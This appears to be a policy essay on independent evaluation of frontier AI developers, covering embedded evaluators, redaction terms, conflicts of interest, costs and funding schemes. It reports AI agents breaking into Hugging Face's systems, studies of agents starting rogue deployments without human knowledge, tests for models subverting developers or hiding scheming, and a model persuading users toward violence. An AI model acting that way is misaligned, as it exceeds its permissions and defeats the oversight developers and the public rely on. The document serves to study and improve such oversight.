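Outside evaluators have traditionally tested nearly finished models shortly before release. METR argued in January 2025 that this is inadequate for managing risk, because a model can be dangerous before its release. Developers use their newest models internally to write code and help with research. GovAI makes the same argument with more recent evidence, including the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing. A test in the week before release would come too late to prevent such an incident.

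Earlier testing also lets evaluators investigate causes. A test of the finished model can show that it deceives people, but not whether training rewarded the deception. Apollo will examine four claims at OpenAI: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developer's intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI will supply training data, records of changes it made during training, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved along the way). These let an evaluator see when a behaviour appeared and look for what changed just before it.

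METR's planned work at OpenAI uses the same idea. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. METR will have the monitoring records and can compare them with what it finds, which is about as close as any current arrangement comes to searching for a shared blind spot.

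The drawback of testing an unfinished model is that further training may remove faults or add new ones before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gave outside testers both early checkpoints and final candidates of its o3 model. Testing both helps, but the tests must then be done twice. Brundage and colleagues warn that any audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. GovAI therefore recommends that embedded evaluators stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. A permanent team would notice changes sooner, but it might also become friendly with the people it is supposed to check.

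### Terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in predefined categories. Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) gives customers' data, confidential legal advice and details of model architecture as examples of what can be redacted.

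OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Each has its own subject, and OpenAI bases access on what the assessment needs. The right-hand column relies largely on Apollo's case because Apollo has published the clearest account of its terms, which Mowshowitz quotes.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | Agreed separately with each assessor |
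| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto it | Assessors publish their own findings, and OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in set categories and decides what falls into them | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
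| What evaluators may say about redactions | That they happened, and whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo may publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

OpenAI said in its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that delays are possible. OpenAI's and Anthropic's redaction terms are more similar than they look. Either company can ask for evidence to be removed, and the evaluators can tell readers that this happened. Anthropic's redaction categories are narrower than "confidential information", but Anthropic decides what belongs in them, and a category such as model architecture could cover a lot.

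The larger difference is that METR can follow up whatever it comes across at Anthropic, while OpenAI's assessors start from a list of agreed questions. OpenAI had previously described its work with outside labs as open-ended testing, in which teams apply their own methods. At OpenAI, METR will still set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, but the agreement is likely to leave out any weakness that neither side thought of when drawing it up. Outside evaluators should be most useful for finding such weaknesses, which is why GovAI wants embedded assessments to cover more areas over time.

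Employees can tell an evaluator things that nobody has written down, such as that people routinely ignore a certain alarm. Under Apollo's rule about staff conversations, OpenAI can keep such a remark out of Apollo's report by declining to confirm it, unless Apollo finds other proof. The rule has a fair justification, since one employee may be mistaken. Apollo is also allowed to say that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would at least learn that something was missing.

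Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought OpenAI had chosen its assessors well, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators on 12 September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but suspects that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger promise.

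Other critics object to the whole arrangement. A month before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, lacks real independence and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

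Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's reports addresses part of this, but not the point about authority. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

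### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. Anthropic says that some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues warn that log-probabilities can let someone work out a model's size and parts of its design. They also warn that an evaluator who studies the safety filters learns how to get around them, and that a dishonest one could use an unfiltered model to plan a cyberattack. They add that people who evaluate several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

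Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole an API key for public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. METR (2026) explained in February that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename.

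Charnock and colleagues think that ordinary precautions from other industries can handle most of these risks. Companies can issue accounts that expire automatically, log which files people open, and have evaluators read documents in a supervised room. GovAI argues that evaluators can work with sensitive systems more securely on a company's premises than from a distance. If so, security is more a reason to supervise evaluators on site than to show them less. GovAI also mentions a motive for limiting access that has little to do with security. Companies may worry that evaluators will discover improprieties, which the public would want to know about.

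METR's work at Anthropic between August and October shows how much evidence redaction can keep from readers. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had a large amount of internal data and, according to Bot Mutiny, conducted about 15 interviews with staff. Anthropic's redactions removed most of METR's best evidence. Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a serious reason, since publishing methods for faster progress could increase the risks METR was there to assess.

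But readers cannot check whether the reason applies to each redaction, and they see only the weaker evidence. The public case relies heavily on benchmark scores, which METR estimates have been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, or 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

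Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report, but urged the US Congress to obtain the full version. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar general practice of publishing a summary and giving an unredacted report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. This would meet Anthropic's objection fairly well, because a regulator is not a rival developer.

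The terms of this assessment also gave Anthropic the right to redact any non-public information. METR had started two months before Anthropic announced terms in October that limit redactions to narrower categories. When METR publishes reports under the October terms, it will become clearer how those categories work in practice.

Even under the looser terms, METR could publish conclusions that Anthropic might not have liked. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) still recommended its original, critical review of an earlier Anthropic report, even though it expected Anthropic to revise that report.

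OpenAI kept more control in June, when its communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, as METR disclosed at the top of the report. Approval does not always lead to heavy cuts. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, writing for METR, listed what it had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. The redactions did not affect METR's conclusions. An approval rule may still influence what evaluators write in the first place, because they know the company will read the draft.

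### What METR left out of its pilot

METR has described in unusual detail how AI companies influence what it can see and publish. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and see their raw reasoning, and gave it non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose. The public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust.

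The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this an improvement. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response. But METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and listed the ways its need for good relations with the companies had affected the work.

Any company could leave the pilot without METR disclosing it, until the company approved the use of its non-public information. Nothing suggests that a fifth company took part and left, but readers would not know if one had. If companies with worse results were more likely to leave, the published report would make the industry look safer than it was.

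Companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction to readers only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the text does not mention that companies removed several interesting supporting details. METR admits that judging relevance was subjective and that it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions.

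In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. Any careful author might cut such a claim, but a flattering claim with equally thin support might survive because nobody would complain about it. METR does not say whether that happened. Even a few cases would matter, since readers use these reports partly to look for early signs of trouble, which are seldom solidly defensible.

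METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This is the most serious omission for anyone looking for shared blind spots. A comparison could show whether a weakness appears at all four companies, which suggests that they rely on the same faulty methods, or at only one, which suggests that the other three know how to avoid it. METR had a rare chance to make this distinction because it had tested internal models from all four in the same month.

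METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for publishing the list. Other evaluators that depend on companies for access face similar pressures and may not have written them down. Brundage and colleagues note that companies usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms.

### Who can use which methods

The companies have given their deepest access to very few organisations. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and has tested internal models from Google and Meta. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Most academics, nonprofits and freelance testers can use only the public interface.

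These outsiders can still review a model's code, audit benchmarks, run contests and measure how much a model helps a novice. But they can't test a closed model without its filters, read reasoning that the developer hides, study the model's activations, compare checkpoints or search the training data. They also can't try to get past the monitors on a company's internal agents. Sometimes they can't even repeat an old test, because the company may have changed or withdrawn the model. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access to the same version for that reason.

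This limits how much a variety of evaluators can find. Teams that use the public interface can't detect weaknesses that show up only in training records or internal systems, just as neither method could detect ten of the weaknesses in the hundred-weakness example. If a model has ten of these and one embedded team misses each with probability 0.4, four remain hidden on average. A second embedded team with the same miss rate, whose misses are independent of the first's, would reduce that to 1.6.

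OpenAI's four assessors cover separate subjects, so often only one team will be able to notice a given weakness. Apollo and METR are an exception, since both will look for misbehaviour that arises in training. Comparing their findings could show how much each had missed, as in capture–recapture, but this requires someone to see both lists in full, and under the current terms OpenAI may be the only one who does.

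Confidentiality also makes it harder for new evaluators to qualify. An organisation needs secure systems, staff who can keep unreleased models secret and perhaps lawyers to negotiate terms. A university group with two doctoral students and an unusual idea probably has none of these, though testing its idea might reveal something new.

Models whose weights anyone can download are an exception. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026 and notes whether the developer took part in each. Twelve were partnerships. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights are public, so METR needed nobody's permission. With the weights, any competent group can remove a model's refusals, read its activations, fine-tune it and repeat the test years later. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts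 such models, told a conference in October that reproducing a test may require the weights.

Downloadable weights don't include the training data or the developer's internal monitoring, and the strongest models remain closed. Evaluators can develop and check white-box methods on open models, but they can't be sure the methods work equally well on closed ones. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies offer some grey-box and white-box tools through an API without handing over the weights. This would let more groups try these methods on closed models, although the companies would still choose the groups.

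## What does outside evaluation cost, and who pays?

Even a model that anyone can download costs money to test. Evaluators pay for computing time, experts, people whose work they can compare with the model's, and sometimes a laboratory. They seldom publish itemised bills, so outsiders have to estimate much of the cost from the amount of work involved.

### What the money buys

Running an AI agent through one short task is cheap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, a little under $2 each. Finding rare failures costs much more, because a good chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 failure takes about 30,000 runs, or about $55,000 for a single model at that price. Longer tasks also use more computing time per run. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists a $600,000 donation in July 2026 solely for its compute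 budget.

A score on a long task is hard to interpret unless someone knows how long the task takes a skilled person. For a set of software tasks called HCAST, METR recorded 563 attempts by skilled people, who worked for more than 1,500 hours in total (Rein, Becker and colleagues, 2025). At an assumed $100 an hour, their wages would come to more than $150,000. Agents have since moved on to much longer tasks. In a benchmark described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they rebuild complex programs without seeing the source code, and they can finish some that would take a person weeks. At the same rate, one person's attempt at a three-week task would cost $12,000, and three attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost $720,000. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are getting harder to measure, and costs like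 these may be one reason.

Specialist evaluators are expensive because AI companies want to hire the same people. METR's assessment of Anthropic between August and October used the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR's founder, Barnes, writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR competes directly with the companies for staff and that fundraising partly limits its hiring.

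Crowds cost much less per hour. Anthropic's public contest in February 2025 paid $55,000 in prizes for about 3,700 hours of attacks, or about $15 an hour. The agent contest that Gray Swan and UK AISI ran that spring offered $171,800 for 1.8 million attempts, or about ten cents each. These figures leave out the cost of writing the scenarios, judging the entries and running the models. They are also low because most entrants win nothing.

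Laboratory trials are probably the most expensive kind of test per result. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI or with the internet alone on a series of laboratory tasks in virology. Its *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reported no significant difference between the two groups in how many people completed the whole series. If each participant had worked 100 hours at $20 an hour, wages would have cost about $300,000, not counting premises, materials or supervisors. UK AISI's study of written laboratory plans avoided most of these costs, but a good plan is weaker evidence than a successful experiment.

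Outside evaluators differ greatly in size. The table's figures for nonprofits come from Epoch AI, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) and, for METR's budget, the page *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc* on Impala, a website that compiles data about nonprofits.

| Organisation | Amount | Period | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About £66 million a year | 2025 | Taxes |
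| CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute | Up to $10 million | 2024 | Taxes |
| METR | About $8.2 million, operating budget | 2025 | Mostly donations |
| Epoch AI | $22.7 million, one grant | October 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
| FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group | Over $30 million, new commitments | 2025 | Several donors |

Grants and commitments may cover several years, so they aren't comparable with annual budgets. METR is much smaller than the companies it assesses. According to Gyges, METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

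### When a different method is worth the price

In the example of a model with 100 weaknesses, one team using method A finds 60. A second team would find another 15 using A, or another 33 using method B. Since 33 / 15 = 2.2, B finds more new weaknesses per dollar as long as it costs less than 2.2 times as much as A. If a second team using A costs $100,000, each new weakness it finds costs about $6,700. At the same price, a team using B would find new weaknesses for about $3,000 each. The two would cost the same per new weakness if the team using B cost $220,000.

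The break-even point is higher if two teams have already used A. A third team using A would add about eight finds, while a team using B would add about 22, so B would be worth up to about 2.8 times the price of A.

A new evaluation method usually costs more the first time than a familiar one. Evaluators who repeat a common method can use free software, such as UK AISI's Inspect or Hawk, a platform METR released this year for running evaluations at large scale. Those who try something new may have to write their own software, recruit doctors or native speakers, and show that the method measures what they say it does. A new organisation also needs secure systems, and possibly lawyers, before a company will give it access.

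Suppose method B costs $150,000 to develop and $100,000 for each model tested. Testing one model costs $250,000, so a second A team is the better buy. Testing two models costs an average of $175,000 each, which makes B the better buy. A funder who pays for one evaluation at a time may turn down methods that would be worth having in the long run.

The cost of checking results also affects the comparison. Suppose it costs $500 to reproduce each reported weakness and compare it with the existing list. Each team in the example reports 60 weaknesses, so checking adds $30,000 whichever method the second team uses. The A team now costs $130,000, and B breaks even at 2.2 times that, or $286,000. This leaves $256,000 for B's evaluation, $36,000 more than without checking. But if the B team also reported 60 false alarms, checking those would cost another $30,000 and use up most of that gain.

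A different method can also be cheap. METR paid maintainers to review 343 code changes, some written by models and others by humans. Even if each review had taken an hour at $150, the fees would have been about $51,000, not much more than Kapoor and colleagues spent running agents through benchmarks. The reviews also found faults that the benchmark's tests could not detect.

### Five ways to pay an evaluator

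Taxes pay for UK AISI and CAISI, so neither needs companies as customers. But a government that wants investment from AI companies, or uses their models, may not welcome findings that those models are unsafe. Governments also choose which subjects their institutes study. When the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Government bodies may also struggle to hire. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps as reasons it may be wise to keep an oversight body separate from the government.

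Philanthropy pays for most of the nonprofits' work, and donors seldom fund the study of problems that don't interest them. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered grants of $0.2 million to $5 million for evaluating AI capabilities, with a focus on global catastrophic risks. Work on common but mild harms may attract no donors. Smaller donors sometimes fill gaps. Founders Pledge describes a $500,000 grant to a team at FAR.AI. The team had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused the same request when a user made it directly. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and greatly reduced the behaviour. The grant pays for the team's next evaluations, for the EU's AI Office.

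Donations can also stop. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. According to Impala, METR's largest grant in 2024 was more than $4.5 million, over half its reported budget for the following year. An evaluator that depends this heavily on one donor may hesitate to publish something that would embarrass the donor or reduce the value of the donor's investments.

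METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts free tokens, meaning free use of their models. It describes the amount as significant and says it uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges argues that the tokens are a form of payment, since they are the main thing the companies sell. They may well be worth millions of dollars, though METR cannot spend them on rent or salaries. Free use also makes it cheaper to test models from the companies that offer it, and an evaluator may worry that a harsh report will end the offer.

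A similar problem can arise between governments. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as depending on who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access, as well as on who the evaluator is. It applies this test to Kenya's part in an international exercise on testing agents. Kenya got its access through the exercise, and the public record does not show how long that access would last or whether Kenya could renew it. An evaluator who loses access when an exercise ends cannot follow up a surprising result. The paper recommends giving every participant models and computing power directly, on written terms that last several years.

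Prizes discourage people from looking for flaws that the rules don't reward. They also pay nothing for a careful search that finds no flaw, so entrants have no reason to write up failed attempts. A funder who wants to know whether many people tried something and failed has to record those attempts, as the OLMo bounty did.

Company fees give an evaluator the most obvious reason to be lenient, since a company that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks selling securities paid agencies to rate them, and could try another agency if the first did not give the top rating. Many securities built on risky mortgages received top ratings and lost their value when house prices fell. In AI, Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. A commercial evaluator may also hope to sell the company other services.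 Kalkar and colleagues would ban evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess, as American law already restricts what auditors may sell to the companies they audit.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to test what happens when an inspector no longer depends on the company under inspection (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The state already required many factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report the results. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

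The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings were accurate. The remaining factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

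Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors tended to report readings just under the limit, which suggests that many made them up. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

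The experiment is good evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid can change what they report. It does not show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers changed the choice of auditor, the payment and the checks at the same time. Random assignment without repeat measurements might have done much less.

AI evaluation also differs from pollution auditing in ways that limit the comparison. An engineer with the right instrument can measure the dust coming from a chimney, but nobody can measure the true number of weaknesses in a model. Gujarat's regulator could punish a factory that broke the limit, and the cuts in pollution probably depended on that threat. The auditors were also commercial firms competing for fees, so the results apply more directly to Accenture than to METR. Even an honest auditor would have reported only on the pollutants that the state required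 every auditor to measure. Paying evaluators from a central pool makes them independent of the company, but not necessarily of each other.

### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard for outside evaluations called AEF-1. According to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), METR staff contributed to it, and it covers independence, access and transparency. The standard's full title refers to minimum operating conditions, and evaluators can publish a completed checklist with their reports.

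Under AEF-1, the company that provides the system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. People who own shares directly in the company, or whose immediate family does, should take no part in the evaluation. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake a competitor owns in it. The checklist covers, for example, whether anyone on the evaluation team currently works for the company or a direct competitor. Readers must judge many of these ties for themselves.

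### Shared funders and old colleagues

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks these rules are far too weak. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) responded in November to an open letter in which the forum called for embedded evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". It mapped the links between AI companies, charities and the forum's members, and found a recurring pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all of them. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI and worked at Longview Philanthropy, a charity whose pooled funds support METR.

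The evaluators' published donor lists support part of this. Coefficient Giving funds both Epoch AI and FAR.AI. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each support both FAR.AI and METR. Gyges also traces an indirect link between Anthropic and METR. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there. Coefficient funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and the programme then gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

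Bak-Coleman relies on a test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy: whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. His argument therefore does not require anyone to have softened a finding. He asks readers to imagine oil companies in place of the AI companies, with a charity between them and the people who assess them. Most people would probably be suspicious of that arrangement. He used AI extensively to draw the map and invited corrections, so individual links may be wrong, but the general pattern is easy to confirm.

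In December, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the AEF-1 checklist in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The checklist's employment question covers only current employees of the company, so it misses anyone who has just left, recently finished a consulting contract or is waiting for a job offer. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

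Bak-Coleman found cases of each kind. One member of METR's team assessing Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's complaint is that this answer was correct under the rule. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its documentation for GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the model. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's February to March risk report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not include his recent job.

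Another gap in AEF-1 is that it forbids the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly forbid a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop the work. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. For comparison, American heart associations treat a link to the maker of a competing drug as a conflict of interest, and they let people with such a link discuss a guideline but not vote on it.

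METR says it tries to remove conflicts of interest and discloses the rest in its reports. It refuses payment from AI companies and donations that frontier AI company employees make or direct. It disclosed the job discussions at Anthropic in the same report as the checklist, so readers could take them into account. But disclosure does not remove the person's reason to please a future employer, and readers cannot tell how much that affected the result.

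Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that AI companies and safety officials also say the field has always been small and that former employees are well suited to evaluating models. Curi gives the example of a lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident who is married to Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher. Christiano later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that he was appointed after the investigation ended.

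The small size of the field is a good reason not to ban everyone who has worked at an AI company, because a ban would exclude many of the people who know how these systems work. A longer disclosure period would exclude nobody, so the same argument is a poor objection to it. The argument is also weaker for subjects such as education or law, where few of the relevant experts have worked at an AI company.

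Kalkar and colleagues recommend banning payment that depends on the result, which would prevent the crudest kind of bias. METR goes further and refuses all company payment. Neither policy addresses an evaluator's hope of a job or of being invited back. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 cannot address companies' use of future access to influence a current evaluation. GovAI suggests fixing the terms of access by contract before a review begins, so that the company cannot cut access if it dislikes the findings. The company could still decline to invite the evaluator back.

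### Do evaluators lend companies credibility?

Outside evaluators may make companies look safer than they are. A company can announce that respected outsiders have examined its model, and few readers will check how much the outsiders saw. The industry is open about this benefit. In its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, lists building confidence in safety claims among the things outside assessments may do. Gyges calls the plan to embed METR at Anthropic a fig leaf.

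The charge is more serious because the relationship is unequal. METR acknowledged that its need to stay on good terms with companies had shaped its pilot. A reader commenting on METR's summary of that report wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

METR answers this partly through what it publishes, including a list of the pilot's limits and criticism of Anthropic's February risk report. That is more criticism than a company seeking only an endorsement would need. But most people will hear that METR agreed with Anthropic, not that it found the company's survey inadequate.

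Evaluators can also argue that, for now, the alternative is no outside evaluation. When laws begin to require outside audits, as in Illinois from 2028, auditors will need skills that voluntary work can help them acquire. This is a reasonable defence of doing the work, but it doesn't justify presenting it as equivalent to regulation. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' efforts are good but depend on their goodwill, which he doesn't think is enough.

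### A pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose replacing that goodwill with a compulsory fund. Their proposal is for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. A separate oversight body would decide which organisations qualify.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that the law would require AI developers, and eventually businesses that use AI, to pay into in advance. Fees would rise with the amount of work a company's systems create, based on factors such as the number of model families and how much they change. The idea comes from American schemes in which public companies pay for the body that oversees their auditors and drug companies pay towards the government's review of their medicines. Kalkar and colleagues also consider voluntary funds, but think their weakness is that they rely on goodwill.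 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a trust that initially received $130 million but still needs Meta to top it up.

A fund administrator, governed independently of both the companies and the evaluators, would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would bid by submitting plans for what they would test and how, and a committee of fixed-term members would judge the plans. The committee would first reject bids that fell short on expertise, methods or security, then compare prices only among the rest. If several bidders qualified, it could rotate the work among them or hold a competition. A company could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or missing qualification, but it could not choose its own evaluator.

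The administrator would pay the evaluator at agreed stages, such as the end of data collection. The evaluator would earn no more for a favourable result or for finding extra faults. Not paying for extra faults removes the incentive to pad the list of faults. Bounty programmes have to judge every report to control such padding.

If a company refused to hand over information, it would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitration authority would make a final and binding decision. If the company disputed a technical finding, a panel of one or more IVOs that had no part in the original evaluation would examine it. The administrator would select the panel, and the panel's fee would come from a protected reserve that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. The record would show any remaining disagreement.

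This resembles the Gujarat system in the most important ways, since the company neither chooses the evaluator nor pays it directly. The oversight body would also inspect a random sample of completed evaluations, as the engineers did with the auditors' measurements. Reviewing paperwork is a weaker check than measuring again, but Kalkar and colleagues also suggest giving evaluators test cases without telling them which ones are tests. If those cases contained planted weaknesses, the oversight body could count how many each evaluator missed, much as the railway researchers did.

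The proposal depends on legislation. Curi reported in September that quick action from Washington was generally considered unlikely, and that the White House preferred the industry to police itself. Tech Policy Press published a plan that could start sooner, in which AI companies would pay into a common fund that the Frontier Model Forum would help set up. But a company could leave a voluntary fund at any time, and the forum represents the companies that the evaluators would assess. Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, because they work for organisations that could apply for the money.

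Price could still work against new methods. If two bids were both good enough, but one repeated a method another team had already used and the other tried something different for twice the price, a committee that compared only the totals would choose the repeat. Yet in the hundred-weakness example, the more expensive team would find more new weaknesses per dollar. The proposed fund includes a separate account for shared methods and new entrants, which could pay to develop new methods and so lower the price of later bids. The committee would also have to know what earlier evaluators had tested and ask each bidder what those evaluators had probably missed.

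## Do evaluators end up using the same methods?

A funder can pay several evaluators and still get much the same test from each, because evaluators borrow from one another even without pressure from a developer. They may run their tests on the same software, use similar AI models to mark the answers and take part in the same joint exercises. Many also learned what to worry about from the same people.

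### One harness for many evaluators

UK AISI open-sourced its evaluation harness, Inspect, in May 2024, and says that governments, companies and academics around the world now use it and its companion tools. Apollo Research had already run tens of thousands of samples on its own harness, but after a three-month trial it dropped that harness and decided to build all its new evaluations in Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists avoiding duplicated effort among the reasons. UK AISI also quotes Apollo as saying that some of Inspect's features, including secure sandboxes (sealed-off environments where an agent can run code), "would take us months to build ourselves".

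Evaluators can also use ready-made tests. A companion collection called Inspect Evals holds more than 200, covering subjects such as coding, reasoning and knowledge. According to UK AISI, it includes most of the benchmarks that leading developers commonly report, so an outside evaluator who uses it may repeat a test that the developer has already run. Staff at both the British and American institutes use the collection. Its maintainers wrote in a funding proposal on Manifund, a website for charitable grants, that six people from UK AISI and two from CAISI sent them detailed feedback in September 2025. They also warned that there is too little incentive to do the slow work of checking benchmarks and testing their code.

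Two evaluators can use the same harness, such as Inspect, but different methods. Inspect's users choose the tasks, instructions, tools and scoring, so Apollo can use it to look for scheming and UK AISI can use it to measure hacking skill. A bug in Inspect would still affect both.

In the hundred-weakness example, a team using method A and a team using method B together miss seven weaknesses. Suppose both run their tests on the same software, and a fault in it hides ten of the hundred weaknesses. The teams then miss those ten and 7% of the other 90, or about 16 in total. If each team had its own software, with a fault that hid a different ten, they would miss about 14, because each could catch some of what the other's software hid.

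So separate software helps only a little here, and sharing could easily do better. If the two teams pooled their effort and halved the faults in the shared software, so that it hid five weaknesses instead of ten, they would miss about 12 in total. But those five would stay hidden however many teams joined, whereas with two separate sets of software, adding teams to both would bring the number missed close to zero. Sharing software therefore makes more sense for two or three evaluators than for twenty.

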